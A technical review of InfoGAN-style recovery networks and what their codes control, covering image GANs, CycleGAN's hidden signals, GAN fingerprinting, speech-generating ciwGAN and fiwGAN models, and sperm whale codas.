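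*Elastic-InfoGAN* (Ojha, Singh and colleagues, 2019) removed that advantage by making some digits much rarer than others. Suppose 1s make up 20 per cent of the training images and 4s make up 5 per cent. Each code value still produces 10 per cent of the generated images. If the generator matches the training data, the 1s must take up two code values and the 4s must share one with another digit. The Q-network may still recover the code perfectly, for instance if one value produces 1s that lean left and another produces 1s that lean right.

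Some code values produced a mix of digits, and in some runs the groups followed rotation instead of the digit. Ojha and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each code value and used a separately trained classifier to label the object in each. To measure how well the code values matched these labels, they computed the normalised mutual information between the two, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. They repeated this for ten models of car, ten models of chair, and a set of five object types such as aeroplanes and bowls, all with unequal class sizes.

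| Training method | Digits | Cars | Chairs | Five object types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN, equal proportions | 0.777 | 0.499 | 0.253 | 0.638 |
| InfoGAN, true class proportions | 0.783 | 0.451 | 0.174 | 0.549 |
| True proportions and contrastive loss | 0.801 | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.531 |
| Learned proportions | 0.836 | 0.400 | 0.236 | 0.603 |
| Elastic-InfoGAN (learned proportions and contrastive loss) | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.790 |

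Using the true class proportions made almost no difference for digits and lowered the score for all the other objects in the table. The contrastive loss, which acts on the Q-network's internal features, helped most with cars and chairs. It trains the Q-network to give similar features to a real image and a slightly altered copy (flipped, cropped or turned by up to 10 degrees), and different features to two different images. Cars then no longer get similar features merely because they share a pose, and the code follows the model of car more closely. For the five object types, the contrastive loss helped only in combination with learned proportions.

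The grouping depends heavily on which features the Q-network uses. Ojha and colleagues say that sorting digits by rotation is a valid way to group unlabelled images, but they preferred to sort by digit because it was more useful to them.

### Recoverable but entangled codes

The continuous variables raise a related problem. Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019) point out in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* that a completely entangled code can have infinite mutual information with the image, as the rotated code in the previous section does. So if InfoGAN separates slant from width, something other than the information objective must be responsible.

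They tested this on dSprites, a set of simple computer-drawn shapes whose true factors (shape, size, rotation and two position coordinates) are known. They relied most on the FactorVAE score. To compute it, the experimenter fixes one true factor, varies the others, and checks which of the network's estimated variables changes least. In a disentangled code, the same variable stays still whenever the same factor is fixed, and the score is 1. The lowest possible score with five variables is 0.2.

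Earlier papers had reported a disentanglement score of 0.59 for InfoGAN. Lin and colleagues added newer techniques for stabilising GAN training to the same implementation and got 0.82. Both versions used the same information objective, so a large part of the disentanglement came from training details unrelated to that objective.

One such detail is that the Q-network's output treats the continuous variables as independent given the image, which can favour codes that keep easy and hard properties apart. Lin and colleagues say the standard version also fixes the width of each bell curve, although Chen and colleagues describe the network as predicting it. When Lin and colleagues let the Q-network model correlations between the variables, the score fell to 0.2. Training also became unstable and stopped early, so the fall is weak evidence that independence had kept the variables apart.

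The paper's remedy, InfoGAN-CR, rewards separation directly. The generator makes two images whose codes share the value of one variable and differ in the rest, and training rewards it when an additional network can tell from the images which variable they share. The average score rose to 0.88. In preliminary trials with this reward but without the Q-network's loss, the score was lower than for plain InfoGAN, so recoverability also contributes. No tested method separated angle from distance when the shapes' positions varied in polar coordinates.

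Feng, Daković and colleagues (2022), in *Analytical Interpretation of Latent Codes in InfoGAN with SAR Images*, trained InfoGAN on radar images of targets and measured properties such as rotation and scale. A single code variable was related to one property by a smooth S-shaped curve. With several variables, each property depended on more than one of them in a complicated nonlinear way. Despite this entanglement, Feng and colleagues could fit formulas that predict the properties from the code, and estimate a suitable code for desired properties.

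### A code in the lowest bits of four pixels

In all these cases the code controlled something visible, but the Q-network's loss doesn't require that. In a grey image where each pixel's brightness is a whole number from 0 to 255, changing the lowest bit (the last binary digit) of that number changes the brightness by only one level, for example from 200 to 201. The lowest bits of four pixels can form 16 patterns, so they could store a ten-valued code without visibly changing the image.

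For c = 7 (0111 in binary), the generator gives the first of four chosen pixels an even brightness value and the other three odd values. No pixel changes by more than one brightness level, so a person sees the same picture for every value of c. A network that checks those four pixels recovers c every time. The bound is 3.32 bits, the same as for InfoGAN on digits. Unlike the cipher in the previous section, this hidden code has no key, and anyone who knows which pixels to check can easily read it.

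A discriminator that read the lowest bits might detect the hidden code, because a code with ten values never uses six of the 16 patterns. A 16-valued code would use all the patterns equally often. In a grainy photograph, the lowest bits are already close to random, so even an ideal discriminator would have almost no evidence of the code. MNIST images are less suitable for hiding a code, because most of the background is exactly black and a background pixel with a brightness of 1 would be unusual.

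The example proves that the losses permit a hidden code. Gradient training might never find this one, since it is hard for a neural network to compute whether a number is odd or even. But jointly trained networks have found other faint signals.

### How CycleGAN stored photographs in maps

CycleGAN, a design from 2017, learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One generator turns photographs into maps and another turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators push the outputs to look like real maps and real photographs. A further loss, called cycle consistency, trains the generators so that a photograph turned into a map and back matches the original, and likewise for maps. This loss was meant to make the map show what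 is in the photograph.

The reconstructed photographs contained details that were not visible in the generated maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the reconstruction had the dots in the right places. Chu and colleagues found this with nearly every photograph. When they strongly amplified the local contrast of a generated map, fine texture appeared in areas that had looked uniform. This texture did not appear when they did the same to a real map.

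They then added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed, averaged over 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed them almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied over distances of two pixels or more, had little effect. The photo generator therefore relied mainly on faint differences between neighbouring pixels, and hardly at all on the roads and blocks that a person sees in the map.

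Chu and colleagues also tested how orderly the signal was. They pasted a tree into a field in the photograph, generated a new map, and subtracted the original map from it. They then did the same with a tree in another place. When they added both differences to the original map, the reconstructed photograph contained both trees and no unexpected artefacts. The change in the map spread far beyond the tree's position, but the tree still appeared when they masked out the distant pixels. Adding the same difference to the map of a different place did not reliably produce a tree.

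Finally, Chu and colleagues started from an arbitrary map and searched for small changes that would make the photo generator produce a photograph of their choice. This worked with practically any map, and the altered map looked unchanged. This is an adversarial attack, which alters an input imperceptibly to force a particular output. They argue that the cycle-consistency loss trains the map generator to carry out this attack all the time. The changes needed became smaller as training went on, so the photo generator was becoming more sensitive to them.

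Their explanation is that a photograph contains more information than a map. Many photographs with different roof colours and trees correspond to one map, so a perfect reconstruction is possible only if the map carries extra information. This difference can't fully explain the hidden signal. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, found signs of one even when translating between two computer-animated actors who perform the same actions against the same background, where neither side contains much information that the other lacks. They also found these signs in two other translation models, UNIT and a version of MUNIT with the cycle-consistency loss.

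Bashkirova and colleagues reduced the hidden signal by adding noise to the translated image during training, before the second generator received it. When frames from a driving game were translated into coloured maps of object types, the added noise cut the reconstruction's sensitivity to noise from 447 to 94 on their scale. The maps' average accuracy per object type rose only from 0.226 to 0.240, compared with 0.404 for a model trained on matched pairs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the hidden signal as letting CycleGAN satisfy its loss without learning the intended translation. The signal does help satisfy the loss, but the small gain in accuracy suggests that most of the translation errors had other causes.

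### Hidden codes that the experimenter draws

CycleGAN's second network recovers a source image, whereas a Q-network recovers a code that the experimenter drew at random. The training signal has the same form in both. One network produces an image from an input, a second network estimates the input from that image, and training adjusts the first network's weights to improve the estimate. A discriminator receives only the generated image. This argument applies to both kinds of input, but the pressure to hide information in the image is stronger when the input is a photograph, which holds far more than a map can show, than when it is a ten-valued variable, whose 3.32 bits fit easily into the choice of a digit.

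Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting*, deliberately hid a code in generated images. They wanted to give every user of an image generator a slightly different copy, so that a fake image could be traced to the copy that made it. They trained a version of StyleGAN2 together with a recovery network, which they called a decoder. The code was 128 random bits, and the usual noise z determined the image's content. An additional loss penalised any difference between two images with the same z and different codes.

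The decoder recovered 99.1 per cent of the bits from new images of faces, and slightly more for bedrooms and cats. By the bound in the previous section, the face images carry at least 118 bits of information about the code. People can't see the difference between images with different codes. Image quality fell slightly, with a standard measure of distance from real photographs rising from 9.4 to 11.5 for faces. In the main version, the code changes the generator's filters. In a variant where the generator receives the code as an ordinary input, the decoder recovered 99.9 per cent of the bits for faces and bedrooms but only 50 per cent for cats, which is no better than guessing.

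Yu and colleagues also retrained the whole system from scratch, as an attacker might. The new decoder recovered the codes from its own generator's images with 99.1 per cent accuracy, but it got only 51.3 per cent of the bits right on images from the original generator, which is close to guessing. Each generator and decoder pair had learned its own way of encoding the bits. A new decoder trained on images from the original generator, paired with their codes, might well have learned that generator's encoding, but the experiment did not include one.

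### Networks that coordinate on noise

Private conventions also turn up in games where one network sends messages to another. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, trained a sender and a receiver on photographs of 463 kinds of object. The sender gets two photographs, one marked as the target, and outputs one of 100 symbols. The receiver gets the symbol and the same photographs in random order, and must pick the target. Both networks receive a reward when the choice is right. The photographs always show different kinds of object, so one would expect symbols that mean something like "dog" or "chair".

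After training the networks, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the photographs with random noise. The receiver still picked the right target 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a harder version of the game, the receiver got different photographs of the same two kinds of object, which should have forced the networks to use concepts. Networks trained on this version were still right 87 per cent of the time on noise.

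The networks' internal representations explain part of this. In the easier game, the similarities between images in the sender's representation correlated at 0.98 with those in the receiver's. They correlated at only 0.33 with the similarities in the input image features, which were the same for both networks. Two avocados with similar input features were dissimilar in the sender's representation, while a cabin and a telephone were nearly identical. When the experimenters switched which of two noise inputs was the target, the most probable symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases, so the symbols seem to encode some comparison between the two inputs.

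Whether a pair of networks can communicate about noise depends on how they were trained. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021), networks trained without random alterations to the images could do so, and their results on noise distinguished them from networks trained with such alterations. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023), all the pairs were at chance on noise. Scores on photographs alone would not have shown which kind of convention a pair had learned.

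### The pressure towards visible features

There are still good reasons to expect InfoGAN's codes to be visible. The discriminator penalises marks that real images lack. The Q-network's branch is small and depends on layers that also have to tell real digits from generated ones, so strokes and shapes are the features most readily available to it. A generator trained on MNIST has to produce all ten digits anyway, so it can assign one digit to each code value without making its images less realistic.

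Results from a model without a Q-network fit this account. *HSIC-InfoGAN* (Liu, Thermos and colleagues, 2022) replaces the Q-network with a formula that measures the statistical dependence between codes and images within each training batch. The continuous variables again controlled rotation and thickness, although one of them also turned some 0s into 8s and some 3s into 5s. Liu and colleagues judged this only by eye. Their formula compares images by pixel distance, so a change in the lowest bits of four pixels would earn practically no reward. The Q-network's loss, by contrast, rewards a faint signal as much as a bold one if the Q-network recovers the code equally well from both.

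The discriminator is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Bashkirova and colleagues note that it never receives a real and a generated image of the same content, so it can't compare a generated image with a clean version. It can only detect whether an image is unusual among real images, and a faint texture may not make it so. Yu and colleagues' generator hid 128 bits in its images despite a strong discriminator. Unlike InfoGAN, their system has a decoder separate from the discriminator and a loss that penalizes visible traces of the code. Sharing layers between the discriminator and the Q-network probably helps InfoGAN, but the Q-network's loss also adjusts those layers and could make them more sensitive to faint patterns. None of these studies compared shared and separate layers while measuring how visible the code was.

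A small code and a Q-network that shares its layers are therefore likely to produce visible features, though this is not guaranteed. Chen and colleagues' pictures, in which one variable changes while the rest stay fixed, are direct evidence that their codes had visible effects, but they do not rule out a faint signal alongside the visible one. For example, if the Q-network still recovered the code from the image of a 7 among the 9s, as the nearly perfect bound suggests, it must have used something other than which digit the image shows. That could be a visible feature of style, or something no reader of the figure could see.

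## Speech generators trained together with a recovery network

Speech is useful for testing whether a recoverable code means anything, because linguists already know which words and sounds a recording contains. Beguš (2020), in *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, adapted InfoGAN to raw recordings of English words. The Q-network in these models shares no layers with the discriminator and is trained only on generated sound. Researchers could therefore later test whether it still worked on real speech, which contains no signals the generator might have hidden.

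### From 100 numbers to a second of sound

The generator takes 100 numbers and outputs 16,384 numbers, which are the successive values of a sound wave about a second long. In the smallest model, five of the inputs form the code and the other 95 are noise, drawn at random between −1 and 1. The training data were 3,205 recordings of five words (*oily*, *rag*, *suit*, *water* and *year*), cut from TIMIT, a collection of American English sentences read by more than 600 people. The networks received no labels, although the sentences had already been cut into words.

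The discriminator scores each recording for realness, and its training widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated recordings. The Q-network has the same design but its own weights, and its last layer outputs an estimate of the code. In each round, the procedure updates the discriminator five times, then the generator to raise the scores of its recordings, and then the generator and the Q-network together to reduce the Q-network's loss.

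CiwGAN (Categorical InfoWaveGAN) sets one code variable to 1 and the rest to 0, so five variables can stand for five words. FiwGAN (Featural InfoWaveGAN) uses every pattern of 0s and 1s, so three variables are enough for eight words and 13 for 8,192. Its Q-network estimates each variable separately, so a single variable may come to stand for a property that several words share, such as the sound [s]. Linguists have described speech sounds with such binary features for decades.

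### Why the code might settle on words

The loss has no term for words. Beguš argues that they emerge because they are the most efficient way for the generator to be informative. The generator has to produce convincing words anyway, and if each code value produces a different word, the Q-network can easily tell the values apart. Beguš concedes that, in principle, "the Generator could associate any acoustic property with the latent code", but on this account any other choice would make the code harder to recover.

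This assumption is plausible for words as different as *rag* and *suit*, but the code could instead be hidden in the audio, like the 128-bit fingerprints in generated images, or control something audible other than the word, such as the speaker's pitch or speed. The experiment's setup also made the code more likely to represent words, because there were as many code values as words and each word had about 640 recordings. InfoGAN had the same advantage with MNIST.

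To find out what the code controlled, Beguš generated 100 recordings for each code value, with the active variable set to 2 instead of 1. A trained listener who did not know the details of the experiment wrote down what she heard.

| Active code variable | *suit* | *year* | *water* | *oily* | *rag* | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Second | 12 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
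| Third | 0 | 0 | 84 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 61 | 26 | 0 | 13 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 2 |

The fourth variable mostly produced *water*, but Beguš assigned it to *oily* because it produced *oily* more often than any other variable did. After further training, *oily* rose from 26 to 37 and *water* fell to 48, which supports the assignment.

By these counts, the word the listener heard carries about 1.5 of the code's 2.3 bits. If the Q-network recovered more than that from the same recordings, it must have used something besides the word, such as the speaker's voice or a signal that listeners miss. Beguš evaluated only the generator in this study and left the Q-network's performance to later work.

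When the model was trained on ten words, nine of them each had their own code value. The remaining value mostly produced sounds that matched none of the ten words, and the tenth word, *rag*, appeared mainly under the code for *dark*. Beguš also trained a 13-bit fiwGAN on all of TIMIT, with 54,378 recordings of about 6,229 different words, and listened to the output of 70 codes. Of these, 29 gave mostly one recognisable word, 27 gave a consistent pattern of sounds that could not be identified as a word, and 14 gave nothing clear. Six of the recognisable words, most of them common, had two or three codes each. Codes therefore still often produced words when their number no longer matched the vocabulary, though most of the 70 had no identifiable word.

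### The word "start"

A fiwGAN trained on eight words produced a word that was not in its training data. Three of the eight words contain [s] (*ask*, *greasy* and *suit*), and their codes all had the first bit on. The code for *dark* did too, although the word has no [s]. About 27 per cent of a sample of the *dark* recordings ended in an [s]-like noise, because TIMIT's speakers often said *dark* just before *suit*. Beguš suggests that the first bit stands for [s].

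When given the code for *dark*, the generator sometimes added an [s] at the front. Two outputs sounded like *start* and two like *sart*. The training data did not contain *start* or any other word with [s] followed by [t]. Beguš's interpretation is that the generator added the [s] associated with one bit to the rest of *dark*. If so, the parts of the code have their own meanings and can produce new combinations.

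The evidence for this reading is thin. Beguš calculates that four given words would share a bit value by chance 8.6 per cent of the time. The first bit also does not consistently control whether [s] appears. Under the code for *dark*, 35 of 100 outputs contained an [s], but with the first bit off, two of the four codes produced [s]-like sounds in 43 and 41 outputs. *Start* shows that the generator can produce a sequence of sounds it was not trained on, but it is weaker evidence about which part of the code was responsible.

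### Setting codes beyond the training range

These experiments use a technique from Beguš (2020), *Generative Adversarial Phonology*. That study used a speech GAN with no Q-network, so all its inputs were noise. Beguš noted which outputs contained [s], used regression to find the noise variables that predicted it, and set those variables to values well outside the training range of −1 to 1. The generator then produced [s] almost every time.

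The effect is even stronger for codes. In the eight-word fiwGAN, a code with its active bits set to 2 produced the expected word about half the time. With all three bits at 5, the generator produced *dark* in 93 of 100 outputs, and at 15 it did so in all 100. The outputs at 15 were nearly identical, even though the 97 noise variables differed each time. *Dark* was one of the best cases, but most of the other codes also produced the same word almost every time at 15. In *CiwaGAN* (2023), an articulatory version of the model, a code value of 20 produced *suit* in 94 of 100 outputs, *greasy* in 72 and *like* in 59.

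This works because of the generator's first layer. *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer* (Šegedin and Beguš, 2025) describes the layer's output as a sum of 100 grids of numbers, one per input, each multiplied by that input's value. A code variable set to 15 contributes 15 times as much as it ever did in training, while the noise contributes no more than before, so the technique shows what the variable adds by itself.

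Setting the code to extreme values does not show how reliably it determines the word at ordinary values. The Q-network's loss depends only on sounds generated with codes of 0 and 1, and neither the Q-network nor the discriminator processed sounds generated with extreme codes during training. Large values can also produce nonsense. One fiwGAN code gave a blend of *like* and *year* at 10 and 15, and the output of the model trained on all of TIMIT became unintelligible.

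In *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Beguš (2020) studied reduplication, in which a language repeats part of a word to change its meaning, and found that extreme values of the code separated plain from doubled words much more sharply than ordinary values did. Beguš trained a ciwGAN with a two-valued code on 996 recordings of one speaker reading invented words, some plain and some with the first syllable doubled, like *pali* and *papali*. The network produced doubled words in 60 per cent of outputs for one value and 22 per cent for the other. When Beguš raised the active variable from 1 to 5, the shares became 87 and 2 per cent.

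At the values used in training, knowing whether a word is doubled gives only about 0.11 of a possible 1 bit of information about the code. At the extreme values it gives about 0.64 bits. Either the Q-network recovered this code poorly, or it relied mostly on something other than doubling.

The same study includes the closest thing to a control, a generator trained on the same recordings without a Q-network. In the training data, words beginning with [s] were never doubled. When Beguš pushed the doubling code and a noise variable associated with [s] far beyond their usual range, the ciwGAN doubled such words in 33 of 100 outputs, producing forms like *sasiyi*. The generator without a Q-network did so in 1 or 4 of 100, depending on which variable Beguš changed, but it too had one or two noise variables closely associated with doubling. The Q-network may help a generator extend the pattern to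 new words, but the generator can learn the pattern without it. This evidence is limited because Beguš compared only one trained model of each kind, and only the ciwGAN had a binary code.

### Giving real words to the Q-network

Beguš and Zhou (2022), in *Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously*, ran the Q-network on real speech. They trained a ciwGAN and a fiwGAN on 4,052 recordings of eight words, then gave the Q-networks 1,067 other recordings from TIMIT and noted which code each network assigned to each one.

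A statistical model that used the assigned code was compared with one that ignored it, to test whether the code predicted the word. The models were scored with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better. AIC equals 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the probability that the model gives to the data. For the ciwGAN, the model that used the code scored 2129.1 and the one that ignored it scored 4448.2, so the code helped predict the word.

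These scores can be converted into bits of uncertainty about each word. The first model has 7 parameters, so −ln L is (4448.2 − 14)/2, or 2217.1 nats. Over 1,067 recordings, that is 2.08 nats or 3.00 bits per recording, as expected for eight words of similar frequency. The second model has 56 parameters, and the same calculation gives 1.36 bits. The Q-network's code therefore carried about 1.6 of the 3 bits needed to identify the word. The fiwGAN, which has only three code variables, made more errors.

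This result is better evidence than high accuracy on generated recordings. A Q-network can score perfectly on those by detecting a private signal that the generator adds. TIMIT recordings contain no such signal, so whatever the Q-network used to obtain those 1.6 bits must be present in ordinary speech. The decoder for hidden image fingerprints, by contrast, failed even on images from another generator of the same design. InfoGAN also classified real digits, but its Q-network shared layers with a discriminator that had trained on them.

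Success on real speech doesn't show which features the Q-network uses. It might separate some of the words by their length or their vowel. The generated recordings might also contain a private signal that the Q-network uses alongside the ordinary features. Comparing its scores on generated and real recordings would help test for such a signal, although a lower score on real speech could also have another cause, such as real speakers being more varied.

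Beguš and Zhou then trained a nine-bit fiwGAN on 757,120 recordings of 508 words from LibriSpeech, a larger collection of English recordings, and tested its Q-network on 10,914 new ones. They picked 20 words at random. A word passed if it was more frequent than any other word under the code the Q-network gave it most often. Four words passed, five tied with others and 11 failed. Beguš and Zhou count the ties as successes and report 45 per cent; without the ties, the figure is 20 per cent. Some of the words had as few as seven recordings, which makes ties more likely.

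The failures had some structure. The most frequent word under one code was *still*, followed by *state*, *stand*, *stood* and *story*. The bits seem to record sounds as well as whole words, which a count of exact matches between words and codes does not measure.

### Changing the bits for [s]

Beguš and Zhou tested this idea on [s] at the start of a word. A regression identified three of the nine bits as the best predictors. Of the real words for which the Q-network assigned 0 to all three bits, 47.9 per cent began with [s], compared with 5.0 per cent of those for which it assigned 1 to all three. Across all 508 words, about 54 (11 per cent) begin with [s]. Beguš and Zhou chose the three bits using the same recordings, which slightly inflates the difference, but that choice alone is very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

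They then ran 20 trials in which they raised the same three bits together in the generator's input, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.2. In each trial, they fixed all the other inputs at random values. In 11 trials, the word began with [s] when the bits were at 0, and the [s] disappeared as the bits increased. In about eight of these, only the first consonant changed much. In the illustrated example, the [s] fades between 0 and 0.8, so the effect does not depend on extreme values.

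The intervention changed only the three bits, so they must have caused the change in sound, which a person could hear. Recovery accuracy alone cannot show this, because a code hidden from listeners could also be recovered accurately. The prediction also came from a different network than the one it was tested on. Beguš and Zhou found the bits by giving real speech to the Q-network, then used them to control the generator.

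Eleven out of 20 may be a stronger result than it appears, because only about half of the real words with these bits at 0 began with [s]. But 20 trials are few, and Beguš and Zhou judged the recordings themselves. It would also help to know how often an initial [s] disappears when one raises three other bits.

### Nasal sounds in the noise variables

In *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, Chen and Elsner (2023) questioned whether single variables control single features of speech. They studied nasality, the resonance produced when air passes through the nose. In French, a nasal vowel can distinguish one word from another. In English, vowels become nasal only before a nasal consonant such as [n], so linguists usually treat this nasality as a side effect of the consonant. A model that learned each language's sound system should represent the two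 cases differently.

Chen and Elsner trained one ciwGAN on 8,729 English syllable endings and another on 4,686 French ones. They generated 3,840 English-like sounds, labelled the nasal ones with a separately trained classifier, and used regression to find the seven latent variables that most strongly predicted nasality. When they varied each of the seven from −5 to 5, only two had strong control over nasality in consonants. When they varied those two together, one accounted for most of the effect. None of the variables they tested controlled nasality in English vowels independently of the consonants.

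The French model had separate variables for vowels and consonants, which fits the linguists' description. But the variables interacted, with nasal vowels appearing mainly when one variable was positive and another was negative, so examining either one alone would not have revealed the effect. The results also depended on how often each syllable type occurred. When Chen and Elsner gave the English model equal numbers of nasal and non-nasal endings, it began to produce some nasal vowels without a nasal consonant. In a similarly balanced French model, they no longer found variables that controlled only the vowels.

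These results are evidence against a simple match between one variable and one feature. They are weaker evidence against recovery networks, because the controlling variables Chen and Elsner name are all noise variables, and their regression plot covers the 97 noise inputs. The Q-network was not trained to recover noise variables, and Chen and Elsner did not test whether the code corresponded to nasality or anything else.

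Their criticism therefore applies to Beguš's earlier claim about noise variables in a GAN without a Q-network, and to the habit of interpreting variables one at a time. It doesn't apply to the match between recoverable codes and words, or to the finding that three bits together control an initial [s]. It does show that a researcher who studies only what the Q-network recovers can miss important features that the noise controls. Nasality was one of the main differences between the training syllables, and the noise controlled it in a model with a working Q-network. In the reduplication study, too, the variable associated with [s] was a noise variable.

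### The weights behind the code

More recently, Šegedin and Beguš examined the generator's weights directly. They trained a ciwGAN on 5,803 recordings of nine words and compared the 100 grids of weights in the generator's first layer, one for each input variable. The nine code variables had larger average weights than any of the 91 noise variables. When the researchers fed the grid of a single code variable into the later layers, without noise, the generator produced a recognisable word, and each variable produced a different one. The nine noise variables with the largest weights produced no words.

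A faint hidden signal would not need large weights, so these findings are good evidence that this code mainly controls audible speech.

Šegedin and Beguš also asked whether the generator stores each word separately. They isolated the part of each grid that produces a vowel and compared 12 such parts. Parts for similar vowels from different words, such as *suit* and *greasy*, tended to resemble each other. The Q-network's loss doesn't require this and, if anything, rewards words that are easy to tell apart. But the parts are not pure vowels, since three copies of one vowel part placed side by side produced an [s] followed by the vowel.

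Some of what a generator learns does not depend on the code. In *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs*, Šegedin (2025) trained some models on six words in which [s] never comes directly before a vowel, such as *scope* and *gasp*, and others on a set that included words like *sap*. Šegedin then skipped the first layer, along with the code and noise, and fed random numbers straight into the later layers. The models produced speech-like sounds that belonged to no particular word. Those trained without words like *sap* still left a longer gap between [s] and the next vowel than the other models did, and skipping the first layer did not significantly change this. The method worked only after Šegedin reduced the first layer's output from 1,024 channels to 8.

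A recovery network can't detect a pattern that the generator follows whatever the code is. If the generator always avoids [s] before a vowel, for example, the absence of [s] there gives no information about the code. The same limit applies to *Deciphering Assamese Vowel Harmony with Featural InfoWaveGAN* (Barman, Mahanta and Sharma, 2024). In Assamese, the vowels *i* and *u* change the vowels that come before them in a word. A fiwGAN trained on 4,789 recordings of 82 words produced new words that followed this pattern, such as *debeku*, and some that broke it. This independently supports the claim that these generators learn sound patterns, but Barman and colleagues analysed the sounds and not the recovery of the code.

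### Sperm whales, where nobody knows the units

*Approaching an Unknown Communication System by Latent Space Exploration and Causal Inference* (Beguš, Leban and Gero, 2023) applies fiwGAN to the codas that sperm whales exchange, which are short series of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. Biologists classify codas by the number and timing of the clicks, but know little about what they mean, so nobody can check the model's output the way a listener can check whether a code value produces the English word *suit*. The team trained a five-bit model on 2,209 codas of the five most common types.

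They treated the trained generator as a randomised experiment. They drew 2,500 sets of noise values and, for each set, varied one bit from −1 to 12.5 while holding the other four at 0. A program counted the clicks in each generated coda. The effect of setting a bit to t is the average number of clicks at t minus the average at a baseline such as −1. They used the same noise sets at every value of the bit, so differences in noise cannot explain the result. They also calculated the average change in clicks for a small increase in the bit, which needs no baseline.

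One bit mainly controlled the number of clicks. As its value rose, the clicks also became closer together and more evenly spaced. Real codas with many clicks also tend to be more regular, but the training data contained no codas with more than five clicks. A second bit raised the average frequency of the clicks, and a third affected how much that frequency varied within a coda. The remaining two bits had no clear effect of their own on the properties tested.

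The bits' effects were mixed together within the training range and separated only at higher values. Beguš and colleagues interpret this as each bit's main effect coming to dominate. The effects were therefore clearly separate only in sounds the Q-network never had to classify. These sounds were also noisier, and when the click counter found several possible answers, it chose the most evenly spaced one, which could make noisy codas seem more regular than they were. A separately trained six-bit model gives the finding some support, since it also had one bit that mainly controlled the number of clicks, with a weaker effect from a second.

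The researchers argue that because the model has only five bits, it should use them for properties that matter for producing convincing codas. But a property can help distinguish recordings without meaning anything to whales. Average frequency, for example, might depend on the individual whale or on how it was facing the microphone. The researchers also had to choose which properties to measure, so the method cannot reveal a unit that nobody has thought of testing. Still, the model recovered the number of clicks, which biologists already considered important, and this gives some reason to take its other two properties seriously as hypotheses.

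Later studies tested those hypotheses on real recordings. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues, 2025) compared the frequency patterns of codas to human vowels. Some codas have one frequency peak per click and others have two, and in some the peaks rise or fall from click to click. These patterns match the two acoustic properties that work with the generator had suggested. In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, the marine biologist Luke Rendell called the comparison to vowels "completely nonsense". He sees no evidence that whales respond to the difference, and suspects that it is an artefact, because each click consists of several pulses that can create ripples in a recording.

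Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, report that the one-peak and two-peak patterns interact with the traditional coda types. A random recording artefact would not produce this interaction, but one that depended on the whales' position might, if whales produce different codas in different positions. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) is more cautious. It feeds rhythm and frequency into separate encoders to study which features distinguish individual callers, without assuming that rhythm and frequency are independent. The generator's role was to suggest what to measure. Finding out whether whales use the difference would require experiments with whales.

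## Recovery networks trained on a finished image generator

A frozen generator cannot adapt to the recovery network, so if that network recovers the code from new images, the images already carried that information. But images the two networks produce together depend on both, so separating their effects requires further tests.

### Learning from generated images alone

The simplest example is the latent regressor, which Donahue and colleagues built as a baseline for their design. It learned from images made by an ordinary GAN trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. To test what it had learned, they reused its layers to recognise 20 kinds of object in real photographs.

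After they retrained all the layers for this task, the latent regressor scored 57.1, only slightly below their jointly trained encoder. But a network whose starting weights came from a simple clustering method scored 56.6 after the same retraining, so the score depends little on having predicted codes. The differences were clearer when they kept the convolutional layers fixed and trained only the last three layers. The latent regressor then scored 47.9 and the jointly trained encoder 48.7, compared with 40.5 for the GAN's discriminator and 39.2 for the clustering method.

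The latent regressor learned its features from generated images only, yet they worked almost as well on photographs as those of an encoder trained on photographs. To predict the codes, it must have used properties that generated and real images share, not only faint signals peculiar to generated images. This is evidence that the code of an ordinary GAN controls such properties. The scores don't show which properties these are, or how accurately the network recovered the codes.

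### Scenes assembled from parts

Chai and colleagues used recovery networks to study how a generator puts a scene together. They froze ProGAN and StyleGAN2 generators of churches, living rooms, cars, horses and faces, and trained recovery networks with the three-part loss on pixels, perceptual features and codes. They also covered random patches of the training images and gave the network each covered image with a mask marking the visible pixels. The loss compared the network's result with the complete image, so the network had to predict what the covered patches contained.

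For the main experiment, a segmentation program cut parts out of different images and layered them from back to front, for example a sky, a building, a tree and a foreground. The collages had gaps, seams and misaligned parts. The recovery network, which had not been trained on collages, turned each one into a code, and the generator turned the code into a picture.

The regenerated pictures were much more realistic than the collages. Chai and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. For ProGAN's living rooms, the collages scored 72.8 and the regenerated pictures 14.9, close to the 13.2 of the generator's ordinary output. For StyleGAN2's faces, the score fell from 92.2 to 24.1, still far from the 2.9 of that generator's ordinary output. A picture that looks real can't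 also reproduce an unrealistic collage exactly, so the network alters the collage, for example by shifting a misplaced tower or changing the colour of a wall.

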